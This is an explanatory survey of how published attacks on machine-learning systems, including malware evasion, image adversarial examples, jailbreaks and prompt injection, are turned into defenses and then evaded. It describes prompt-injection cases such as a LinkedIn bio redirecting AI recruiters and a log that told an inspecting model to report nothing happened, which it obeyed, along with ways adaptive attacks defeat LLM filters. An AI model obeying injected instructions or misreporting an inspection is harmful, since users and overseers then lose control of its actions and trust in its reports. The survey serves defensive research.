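# Turning published attacks into defenses, and the attacks that follow

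## How a published attack becomes a defense

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine-learning systems fail and how developers can stop them. These systems include antivirus programs trained to detect malicious files, software that recognizes faces and road signs, and the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers publish many attacks on all of them. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and mid-2024.

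Once an attack is published, people who want to misuse it can copy it. The system's developer can also copy it and use it to build a defense that stops the next person who tries it. Attackers then have a reason to change the attack, and the defense's value depends largely on how easily they can do so.

An attack technique is a repeatable method for making a system fail, and a single malicious file or prompt is one instance of it. A variant uses the same idea but changes its form enough to get past a defense based on the original.

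### Four kinds of attack

Malware evasion means altering a malicious program so that a detector lets it through while the program still does its work. A harmless file shows the principle. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European antivirus research body EICAR, offers a tiny program that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as a virus, so that customers can test their scanners without handling a real one. EICAR also supplies the file inside a zip archive, and inside two nested archives. Zipping changes the bytes on the disk but not the contents, so a scanner that compares only the outer file with its records will find nothing. EICAR says that good scanners open the first archive and may open the second.

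An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice or care, so that a model gives a wrong output. NIST describes an early demonstration in which printed eyeglass frames could make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else, though they would hardly fool a person.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user help that its developer meant it to refuse. Real jailbreaks are awkward to demonstrate because they are used to get dangerous material, so in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used a harmless word instead. They trained three small language models never to write "purple". When they asked one of the trained models what red and blue make, it described a color somewhere between the two. In this setting, a jailbreak is any input that makes a trained model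 write "purple".

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* describes a software developer who, tired of automated recruiters, added a line to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that processed it to address the developer as "My Lord" and write in the English of the year 900. A recruiter's pitch for a financial-crime startup then arrived in something close to Old English.

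*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user, typically to steal private data, delete files or send unauthorized email. NIST traces prompt injection to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through one channel, so nothing reliably separates text to summarize from text to act on. The term is also used more loosely, as when NIST calls an attack by the user "direct" prompt injection. Jailbreaks have had most of the attention. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the attack literature, found 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking in 712 papers, compared with 472 mentions of prompt injection in 192 papers.

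### Three forms of reuse

The easiest defense to make from a published attack is a detection rule, a fixed test that an input either meets or fails. A defender can write one within minutes of getting a single sample. EICAR's test file is the extreme case, because it must begin with a particular string of 68 characters and only blank characters may follow. A rule that checks for that string takes almost no computation to run and rarely flags a harmless file, because harmless files don't begin with those characters. But it also misses a malicious file that somebody has repacked, because the repacked file doesn't begin with them either.

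Text is even easier to disguise than software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that attackers can change the formatting, script, Unicode characters, word breaks or language of a text while keeping its meaning. Any of these changes can defeat rules that match words. The survey recommends converting unusual characters to a standard form before running any checks, and adding checks on the text's meaning and on what the model is about to do.

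A developer can also use adversarial training, which trains the model itself on attacks, each paired with the correct response, which might be a refusal or the true label of a doctored picture. This usually requires many examples, but Kim and colleagues used only ten, all of them adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string of characters that a search program finds by trial and error, and it makes a model misbehave when added to the end of an ordinary question. They attached one of the ten at random to half of their training questions.

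An attack's code is more useful for defense than any collection of attacks it has already produced, because a developer who has the code can generate fresh attacks against the model as it changes during training. This is the idea behind the min-max formula used for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues argue that only training on fresh attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack used in the training loop. Training on either saved or fresh attacks requires retraining the main model, and NIST warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

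The same examples can instead train a separate filter, a model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Three of the filters that Nasr and colleagues examined, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The harmless prompts matter as much as the attacks because the filter has to learn to tell the two apart. Developers like this approach because they can retrain the filter whenever a new attack appears, without changing the main model.

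A filter of this sort is still a neural network, so it has a neural network's weaknesses. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), the blog post that gave prompt injection its name, includes an example by Marco Buono, who asked a language model to inspect a log for signs of injection. The log contained an instruction for the inspector to report that nothing had happened, and the model followed it.

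What a paper publishes therefore limits what a defender can build from it. One sample is enough to write a rule, and a few hundred are enough to build a filter or run a round of training. Code can supply examples for either, and can generate new ones when the originals are out of date. If the paper only describes the attack in prose, a defender can write examples from the description with some work, but an attacker can do the same.

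### Measuring a defense

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It is easy to compute for an image classifier, because the label is either right or wrong, but much harder for a language model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that human raters disagree about what counts as harmful, and that a model may give an agreeable but useless answer that neither refuses nor helps. As a result, two papers can report different rates for the same behavior.

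A low attack success rate proves little by itself, since a filter that blocks everything achieves zero. It should be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the defense blocks. Even a 1% false positive rate means that a service with a million harmless requests a day blocks 10,000 of them.

Evaluators also have to choose which attacks to test with. A static test runs the defense against a fixed set of known attacks, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. This matters because security is a worst-case property. Kim and colleagues point out that a defense's performance against one attack is only an upper bound on its true strength, which a cleverer attack may show to be lower.

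Suppose researchers publish 100 jailbreak prompts, and a company trains a filter on them. The filter blocks all 100, along with 10 of 1,000 harmless requests. That gives an attack success rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 1%, which looks excellent on paper.

Now someone rewrites each of the 100 prompts, keeping the trick but changing the words. The filter stops 30. If the model behind it complies with every prompt that gets through, the attack success rate is 70%. The company could make the filter stricter, so that it stops 80 of the rewritten prompts, but it would then block 150 harmless requests in 1,000, and customers would complain. Or the company could add the 70 missed prompts to the training data. The filter would then stop every attack published so far, and the static test would show 0% again, but that result wouldn't indicate how well the filter would handle the next rewrite.

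The numbers are invented, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports similar real ones. Young tested ten publicly available filters on 1,445 prompts, most of them from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, scoring 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones. Its overall score was still 85.3% because the new prompts were only a tenth of the total. Filters from the LlamaGuard family let through 97–99% of harmless prompts, as they should, but recognized only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones.

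Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the filters' training data. That is plausible, but the study cannot determine whether it happened, because the new prompts were not rewordings of the old ones. Many were disguised as business or research requests, and they may have been harder. A small gap also doesn't guarantee that a filter is good. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts, but it was one of two filters that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

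This kind of leakage does happen. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a new filter, reports that it caught 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian prompt-injection test, but warns that the figure is not an independent estimate because part of the test set had been in the training data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a Protect AI detector got a perfect F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified) on a test that overlapped with public data, and a score of zero on 200 prompts that were new to it. The zero probably understates the detector's ability, because those prompts, taken from the public test set JailbreakBench, are plain harmful and harmless requests with no disguise, and the detector is built to spot manipulation.

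All of these are static tests, even the ones with new prompts, since nobody tuned the prompts against the filter. The purple experiment also tested prompts tuned against the defense. After training on their ten suffixes, Kim and colleagues first tried ten new ones, which the same search program had produced against the earlier version of each model. All three models avoided the word "purple" every time. Then the researchers ran the search again on the newly trained models. Two of them now avoided the word in only 8.7% and 0% of cases. The third kept avoiding it until the researchers changed how the search formatted its prompts, and then avoided it in only 7.7% of cases.

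Adversarial training made the attack harder. Against one of the models, the search needed a suffix of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 500 steps before the training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps afterwards. Having to do several times as much computation might deter a casual attacker, but it would not stop one who could spend an afternoon using a rented graphics processor. The attackers in this experiment had full access to the models' internals, which outsiders usually do not have with a commercial system.

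Results like this are typical. Schwinn and colleagues write that most of the improvised defenses for image classifiers eventually failed, often to attack methods that already existed when the defense came out. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve language-model defenses, and adaptive attacks got past all of them. NIST advises researchers who propose a defense to try to break it themselves, but acknowledges that few do so thoroughly because the work is slow and difficult.

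Adaptive attacks don't require a laboratory either. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could follow an instruction contained in a text submitted for translation instead of translating the text. A day later Goodside proposed fixing this by wrapping the text in quotation marks within a fixed format. According to Willison's post, Brian Mastenbrook then wrote a text that imitated a finished translation in that format and put the instruction after it. Criminals often use simpler methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, where the adversarial examples found among real submissions relied on cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimization.

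Persistence also helps the attacker. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) objects to filters that are 95% effective, arguing that somebody will find the remaining 5% and post it online. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, fourteen attempts give the attacker slightly better than even odds of success, and fifty give about a 92% chance.

Reusing published attacks is still useful. Many people who find a jailbreak online will paste it in unchanged, and a filter that detects only the original will stop them. For that reason, Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one limited layer of defense, even though they broke every filter they tried. A static test fairly measures protection against copied attacks, but it is misleading when a developer presents the result as evidence of protection against the underlying technique.

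### Three questions for each case

A defense that appears after an attack is published may not derive from it. Showing that defenders reused the attack requires evidence linking the two, such as a training set that contains the published examples or a developer's statement that names the attack.

A defense may hold against the original attack for years but fail against a variant within a day, so the two times are measured separately. The purple models' defense failed against a variant that quickly, counting from the end of training to the next run of the search. It also matters who broke the defense, since a researcher with full access to a model can break it long before any criminal tries.

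In response to a defense, attackers may reword the attack, switch to another technique, move to a less protected system or give up. Only rewording shows up reliably in research papers, where the attacker and the defender are often the same people.

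## Malware detection: signatures, learned detectors and evasion

Malware detection is the longest-running case of defenders reusing attacks. Virus writers and antivirus companies have been responding to each other for more than thirty years. Many of the attackers were outsiders, not researchers testing their own work, so the case shows what real attackers did once defenders could detect their malware.

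### Signatures

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The first viruses made identical copies, so they were easy to catch. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how an antivirus researcher read through a sample's machine code and picked out a signature, a sequence of bytes that was unique to the virus and appeared in every infection. The scanner carried a list of signatures and searched the programs on a customer's computer for all of them.

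Most viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the program they infected. Instead of searching whole files, which was slow, scanners could find the vast majority of viruses by reading less than 8 kilobytes per file. This stopped being enough in 1992, when a virus called Commander Bomber began appearing in unpredictable parts of a file. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, a chapter of a history by the antivirus company Dr Solomon's, scanners then had to read the entire file or use a better method of choosing where to look.

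Virus writers tried to evade signatures by encrypting the virus with a different key for each infection. Nachenberg illustrates this with an alphabet cipher. Shifting each letter by one turns "VIRUS" into "WJSVT", and shifting by two turns it into "XKTWU", so the copies no longer match. But the virus has to decrypt itself before it can run, and the short routine that does this has to stay unencrypted, so antivirus companies took their signatures from that routine instead. Some of these signatures were only 10 to 15 bytes long, and a short sequence is more likely to appear by chance in a harmless program. To avoid false alarms, scanners confirmed a match by trying a few simple ciphers on the rest of the file.

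Polymorphic viruses vary even the decryption routine, the last part that had stayed fixed. They carry a mutation engine that writes a new routine for every infection. The routines all do the same job with different instructions, and the more complex engines could produce billions of billions of billions of them.

### The Mutation Engine

One of these engines, the Mutation Engine, was itself a published attack. A Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger uploaded it to bulletin boards around the start of 1992, with documentation and a demonstration virus. Anyone who could write a simple virus could then make it polymorphic by linking in the engine.

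Yetiser (1992), in *Mutation Engine Report*, explains why no signature would work against the engine's encrypted output. Processors of the time could do the same computation with many different registers and instructions. The engine exploited this, varied the length of its routines and padded them with redundant steps. Yetiser had to study the engine itself, and found that its output fell into four types. Three types each needed their own detection algorithm; one of these made up 91% of the output, and the other two were rare. The remaining 5.5% was unencrypted, so an ordinary signature was enough.

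Yetiser then infected 1,000 small programs with each of two viruses that used the engine. A detector built on the four types found all 2,000. Two popular scanners found every copy of the first virus but correctly identified only 93.5% and 93.6% of the copies of the second. They flagged nearly all the rest under the wrong name. One scanner missed three files outright, and its quick-scan mode missed everything.

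Scanners did worse in other tests. Ször and Ferrie recall in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that most scanners missed some files infected through the engine, occasionally as many as 10%. Such a miss rate is more serious for a virus than for a file that can't copy itself. If the owner keeps restoring the infected files that the scanner finds, the virus keeps spreading from the missed ones until every program on the machine has an infection that the scanner can't detect.

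According to the Dr Solomon's history, the better antivirus companies quickly shipped a detector that found 90–99% of infections, and later one that found all of them. They also expected many viruses built on the engine, but only a dozen or two appeared (33, according to a later introduction to Yetiser's report). The history attributes this to virus writers soon realizing that a scanner able to detect one of these viruses could easily detect the rest. This is an antivirus company's guess about its opponents' motives, but it makes sense, because everyone who used the engine depended on the same disguise and the antivirus companies had a copy of it.

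The idea lasted longer than the Mutation Engine's code because other people wrote new engines. Yetiser had expected this, and had found at least two ways to make the Mutation Engine's output less predictable. Yetiser left them out of the report, along with the details of the detection algorithms, for fear that virus writers would use them.

### Emulation and metamorphic viruses

Writing a special detector for each engine took skilled work, sometimes months of it. In the mid-1990s several companies found a more general method, emulation, which Nachenberg calls generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspicious program in a simulated computer, where it can't do damage. If the program is a polymorphic virus, it decrypts itself, and the scanner searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. The decrypted body was the same in every copy of a virus, so one signature per virus was enough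 again.

This also changed the relative effort of attack and defense. Nachenberg estimates that a virus writer often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine, while a researcher with an emulator could add detection for the resulting virus in minutes or hours.

The weak point was deciding when the scanner should stop running a program. Running every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but nobody would put up with such a slow scanner. If the scanner stops too soon, it can miss a virus that starts with instructions that do nothing. Virus writers noticed this, and Ször and Ferrie describe Win95/Bistro, a virus from October 2000 that could start with a block of idle code that ran for millions of steps.

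Scanners also used heuristics, which are rules about suspicious traits. These can flag a file that matches no signature, but they are less exact. In Yetiser's test, the scanner failed to identify three files but still gave a "suspicious" warning for one of them, with a wrong guess about which virus it was.

Metamorphic viruses were a harder problem because they rewrote their own code in each generation, so they had no constant body to decrypt. The early ones made only superficial changes. Win95/Regswap, from 1998, changed which registers it used, so a signature with a few wildcards could still match it. Win32/Ghost shuffled its ten subroutines, which gives 3,628,800 possible orders, but scanners could still search for strings inside each subroutine. Win95/Zperm, from 2000, scattered jumps through its code and never assembled a fixed version of itself, even in memory, so no search string could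 find it and each scanner needed an algorithm written for that virus.

How long customers waited for such an algorithm depended on how the company had built its scanner. Some scanners could receive a new algorithm in a routine database update. Ször and Ferrie warn that customers with other scanners might wait weeks or months for a new version of the product.

### Why no detector is perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly separate all viruses from all other programs. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Someone can then write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

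Watching what programs do doesn't avoid the problem, because a legitimate program can meet Cohen's definition of a virus. Cohen gives the example of a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) compiling a new version of itself.

The theorem rules out a detector with no false alarms and no misses. A detector can catch every virus by flagging every program, but Cohen suggests accepting some errors of both kinds to catch most viruses. Cohen also points out that a defender can find a scheme to detect any particular virus, but some virus can get past whatever scheme the defender picks. For example, a scanner that looks for "1234567" in the first line of a program will catch a virus that begins that way, until the virus writer changes the line to "123456". Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that solutions can still work well in practice despite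 the theoretical impossibility. How well they work, and for how long, depends on how hard evasion is for the attacker.

### Learned detectors

Signatures and emulators can detect a virus only after somebody has analyzed it. A learned detector is a model trained on many malicious and harmless files, in the hope that it will also recognize malware nobody has studied. Most of the research concerns static detectors, which classify a file without running it.

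One approach is to describe each file by a list of measurements. The EMBER datasets, which began with a 2017 edition, made this approach easy to study. The newest version, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), has more than 3.2 million files collected between September 2023 and December 2024. It represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers that describe features such as its size, its headers, its text strings and how random its bytes look. MalConv, a neural network, instead reads up to 2 megabytes of a file's raw bytes. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) used a version that classified 98.5% of unseen files correctly and caught 96% of the malicious ones when set to flag only 0.1% of harmless files. A strict setting matters because most computers hold many harmless programs for each malicious one.

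Learned detectors also depend on earlier defenses for their labels. EMBER2024 counts a file as malicious if at least five antivirus products with no known ties to each other flag it.

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a reinforcement learning system, which tries actions and learns from rewards, could learn to alter malware so that a learned detector missed it. PE is the format of Windows programs. The system's actions were changes meant to leave the program working, such as renaming a section, adding unused material or compressing the file. It got a reward whenever the detector classified the altered file as harmless. It saw only the detector's verdict, not its score or inner workings, and could make up to ten changes per file.

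The evasion rate on unseen files ranged from 10% to 24%, depending on the kind of malware. Random changes did almost as well, at 9% to 23%, so learning which changes to make helped little. The researchers also uploaded altered files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. For the general malware collection, the median number of products that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the learned changes, and to 16 after random ones. However, VirusTotal doesn't run the products' full protection. When the researchers ran ten of the altered files, two no longer worked properly, so some of the apparent evasions were just broken programs.

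Anderson and colleagues released their code so that other researchers could test their own detectors and attacks. Later attacks evaded detection more often. *MERLIN* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning evaded MalConv every time, a model trained on EMBER 67–74% of the time and a commercial antivirus product 30–70% of the time, depending on the learning method. Its tools and targets differed from the 2018 ones, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly. *MERLIN* also proposes that companies use the altered files to prepare for such variants before attackers produce them.

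### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber fooled a commercial learned detector, the antivirus product of BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance, with a method much cruder than reinforcement learning. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the product scored files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). It used about 7,000 features, many of which recorded only whether certain strings appeared in the file.

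The product also kept a short list of exceptions that could overrule the model, including one for a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the model had once flagged the game by mistake, and that Cylance had later retrained it to trust similar files. So they copied the text strings from the game's main program and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, which raised its score from −852 to 999. The added text did nothing when the tool ran. If the researchers were right, Cylance's fix for a false positive had made the attack possible.

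The trick worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a larger set of 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed as harmless after the researchers added the strings several times. The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), cites a reported success rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% from Cylance's internal tests, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

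Cylance released a patch in response to Skylight's attack three days after it was published. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. But Cylance disputed how serious the flaw was. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company said it was "not a universal bypass" and affected only one component in certain circumstances.

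The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular strings and make similar tricks harder to find. But it also expected the remaining features to give attackers enough freedom to evade detection, because researchers had already fooled similar neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. It told customers not to rely on the patch alone.

Skylight published without first giving Cylance a chance to fix the problem, SecurityWeek reported. It did withhold the name of the game so that Cylance would have time to act before criminals could copy the method, according to a news story preserved in the AI Incident Database. Seven weeks later Skylight released both the name and the list of strings, which together gave readers a ready-made bypass. It wrote the same day that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition, and that it could not verify the company's assurance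 that the business edition was safe.

### Training detectors on attacks

Anderson and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They added 1,543 altered ransomware files to the detector's 100,000 training files, retrained it and tested it on new ransomware. The evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%. This is a small change on a test of at most 200 files, and the attacking system had trained only against the old detector. The researchers also found that their editing software left odd section names in every file it touched, so the retrained detector may partly have learned to recognize that software instead of the malware.

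*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks and four defenses and found that adversarial training was the only defense borrowed from image classification that worked well on malware.

Lucas and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on MalConv. They used three attacks from earlier research, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The in-place attack rewrites parts of the program's code without changing what it does. The displacement attack moves pieces of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect, like those the metamorphic viruses used as padding. The Kreuk attack, named after its lead researcher, adds bytes to the end of the file, as the Cylance bypass did, but the bytes are chosen to mislead the model as much as possible.

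During training, the researchers kept generating new attacks against the latest version of the model. They then ran the full attacks on the finished models, using 100 malicious files the models had never seen. They also trained models on random changes of the same kinds, to see whether variety alone would be enough.

| Attack | Success against the original model | After training on random changes | Best result after training on the attack |
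|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 78% | 5% |
| In-place | 26% | 26% | 6% |
| Kreuk | 84% | 79% | 30% |

These results are much stronger than those of the "purple" experiment, and the training method may explain some of the difference. Kim and colleagues trained on saved attacks, as did Anderson and colleagues. Lucas and colleagues instead generated new attacks throughout training, which Nasr and colleagues consider essential.

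Training on one attack reduced the success of others by up to 65%, depending on how similar the attacks were. A light version of displacement training reduced the in-place attack's success by 26%, but the Kreuk attack's by only 6%. Both success rates fell by at least another 20% when the researchers let the displacement attack run for longer during training, which gave it time to refine its choice of inserted bytes. A model trained on three kinds of attack at once did almost as well against each attack as the best specialized model. The experiment used only attacks that researchers already knew about, so it can't show how the models would do against a new kind of attack. It also covered only uncompressed programs of one older Windows type.

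Too much adversarial training could ruin the detector. When the researchers trained a model on Kreuk attacks that added more bytes, its detection rate on ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17% at the same false positive rate. Training on smaller additions gave better protection and reduced ordinary detection less.

The training also required a lot of computation. The researchers estimated that generating the in-place attacks for one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years on a single worker with the original code. They made the attacks faster, cut them short and spread the work over thirteen servers, which reduced a training pass to between one and ten days. They also tried a shortcut called Greedy, which overwrites the most influential bytes without checking that the program still runs. It gave some protection against all three attacks. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary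 Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a later paper on reducing the computation, calls the shortcut promising but far less effective.

### Decay and updating

A detector also gets worse over time even when nobody is targeting it, because malware and harmless software both keep changing after its training data is collected. Joyce and colleagues call this concept drift, and note that a detector is less accurate on malware newer than its training data. Drift and evasion are hard to separate in practice, because people write new malware partly because scanners have learned to recognize the old.

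EMBER2024 gives some idea of how quickly malware changes. Its training set covers 52 weeks and its test set the following 12. In those 12 weeks, 75 malware families that were absent from the training set appeared at least ten times each. They account for 2,709 files, or just under 1% of the malicious files in the test set, though this leaves out smaller families and files that could not be assigned to a family. By contrast, twelve large families supplied 34% of all the malicious files in the training and test sets. Knowledge of old malware therefore stays useful for some time, though it is never complete.

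Updates help antivirus products detect some of the malware they initially miss. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. When VirusTotal scanned them again at least 30 days later, five or more independent products flagged each one. The data doesn't show how many of the files had already done damage by then. The dataset also labels a file harmless if no product flagged it on the later scan, so the most successful malware of the period may be mislabeled.

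Slow detection is still useful when attackers plan to reuse the same program many times. Once an antivirus company receives one victim's copy, it can send out an update that protects customers the attacker hasn't reached yet, and the attacker has to change the program again. Makers of learned detectors had promised models that could run for years without such updates. Skylight objected that a fixed model fails against attackers who adapt, and recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown files, alongside older methods. After the bypass, Cylance itself called its models "living models" that need periodic retraining.

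## Image classifiers: training on adversarial examples

Lucas and colleagues protected their malware detector by generating new attacks throughout its training. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which has the best-documented cycle of attack and defense in machine learning. Nearly all the attackers and defenders were researchers who published their methods, so it is usually clear which attack a defense drew on and how soon someone defeated it. Most of the attackers had full access to the model, which criminals usually lack.

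Three public image collections come up repeatedly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains tiny color photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

### The fast gradient sign method

Developers train a classifier by reducing its loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. They compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then adjust the parameters to lower it. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels of a picture and change them to raise the loss.

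Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, y is its true label, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓL, has one number for each pixel value. The sign function reduces each number to its sign, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change, so almost every pixel value goes up or down by exactly ε.

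Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes work because neural networks behave largely linearly. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, the total rises by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so if the weights have an average size of 0.1, a shift of 0.01, which nobody would notice, raises the total by about 3.

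Earlier attacks needed a slow optimization for every picture, which made training on them impractical. The new attack needed only one gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could attack the current version of the network throughout training. They gave ordinary and attacked pictures equal weight. On MNIST, the network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, because random changes mostly cancel out.

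### One step and many

An attacker can also take several small steps instead of one large one, recomputing the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested whether training on one-step attacks would stop this iterative attack. They trained a large ImageNet classifier on batches of 32 pictures, 16 of them altered with a variant of the fast gradient sign method that pushes each picture toward the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

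The training raised accuracy against the one-step attack, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, from 27.2% to 74.5%, almost matching the model's 77.6% on untouched pictures. Accuracy against the iterative version was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a model without the training.

A model trained on one-step adversarial examples can remain vulnerable to iterative attacks because a gradient describes the loss only very close to the original picture. The model can do well in training by distorting the loss there, so that the gradient points toward a harmless change while other changes of the same size still fool it. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can find those other changes.

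Kurakin and colleagues also found an effect they called label leaking, in which models trained on fast gradient sign examples classified attacked pictures more accurately than untouched ones. The formula uses the true label to compute the change to each picture, so the change carries a clue to the label, which the models had learned to use. The malware detector that Anderson and colleagues retrained may have learned a similar shortcut.

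### Defensive distillation and the ten detectors

Other researchers tried to do without attack examples. The best known attempt was defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. A classifier's last stage converts raw scores into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a number called the temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer trains one network this way, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's softened probabilities, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an existing attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

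Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner posted an attack on defensive distillation in July 2016 and published stronger ones in 2017. They found that resetting the temperature made the network's raw scores so large that its probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1. The gradient then became so small that the computer rounded it to zero, leaving the old attacks with no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient from the raw scores instead, and their attacks succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. Distillation had disabled the usual way of searching for adversarial examples without making the network harder to fool.

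Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors, which are filters that run before or alongside the classifier to recognize adversarial pictures. Some checked for statistical oddities, and others were networks trained on known adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner changed the quantity their attack optimized so that it searched for pictures that would fool both the classifier and the detector, and they defeated all ten detectors.

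### The min-max objective

A defense built against a list of attacks can fail as soon as someone adds to the list. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead by defining every change an attacker was allowed to make, and then trained the model against the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname*{average}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

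The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- 𝒮 is the set of allowed changes. For CIFAR-10, an attacker could move each pixel value by up to 8 levels.
- δ is one of those changes, and x + δ is the altered picture.
- The maximum picks the change that gives the highest loss. This is the attacker's problem.
- The average is of that worst-case loss, taken over the kind of pictures and labels the classifier will meet.
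- The minimum over θ is the developer's problem, which is to find parameters that keep the average low.

Ordinary training is the special case where no change to the image is allowed. Training on examples from the fast gradient sign method also fits the formula, but it estimates the maximum crudely, using a single step.

If the worst-case loss were low for every picture, no allowed attack could succeed, including attacks nobody had invented yet. But researchers can't compute the worst-case loss exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues estimated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point among the allowed changes and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a step goes outside the limit, PGD moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point. For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of 2 levels each. For every batch of training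 pictures, they ran this attack on the current model and then updated the model on the results.

The approach depends on PGD finding changes close to the worst possible ones. To check whether it does, the researchers ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but the loss was nearly the same in all of them. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their experiments didn't prove this, so they published their code and invited others to attack the models.

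Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of training attack matters. Each column gives the share of pictures that the same large network classified correctly after a different kind of training.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training on fast gradient sign | Training on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign attack | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
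| PGD attack, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

The model in the middle column has the best score against the fast gradient sign method, the attack it trained on. Because of label leaking, that score is higher than its score on untouched pictures. The same model has the worst score against PGD, so a developer who tested only with the first attack would have chosen the wrong model.

A saved set of attacks covers the weak points of one version of a model. As training corrects those points, other changes to the input become the most damaging, and the saved set has no examples of them. Running the attack inside the training loop finds the new weak points as they appear, so the model can do well only by handling all the allowed changes.

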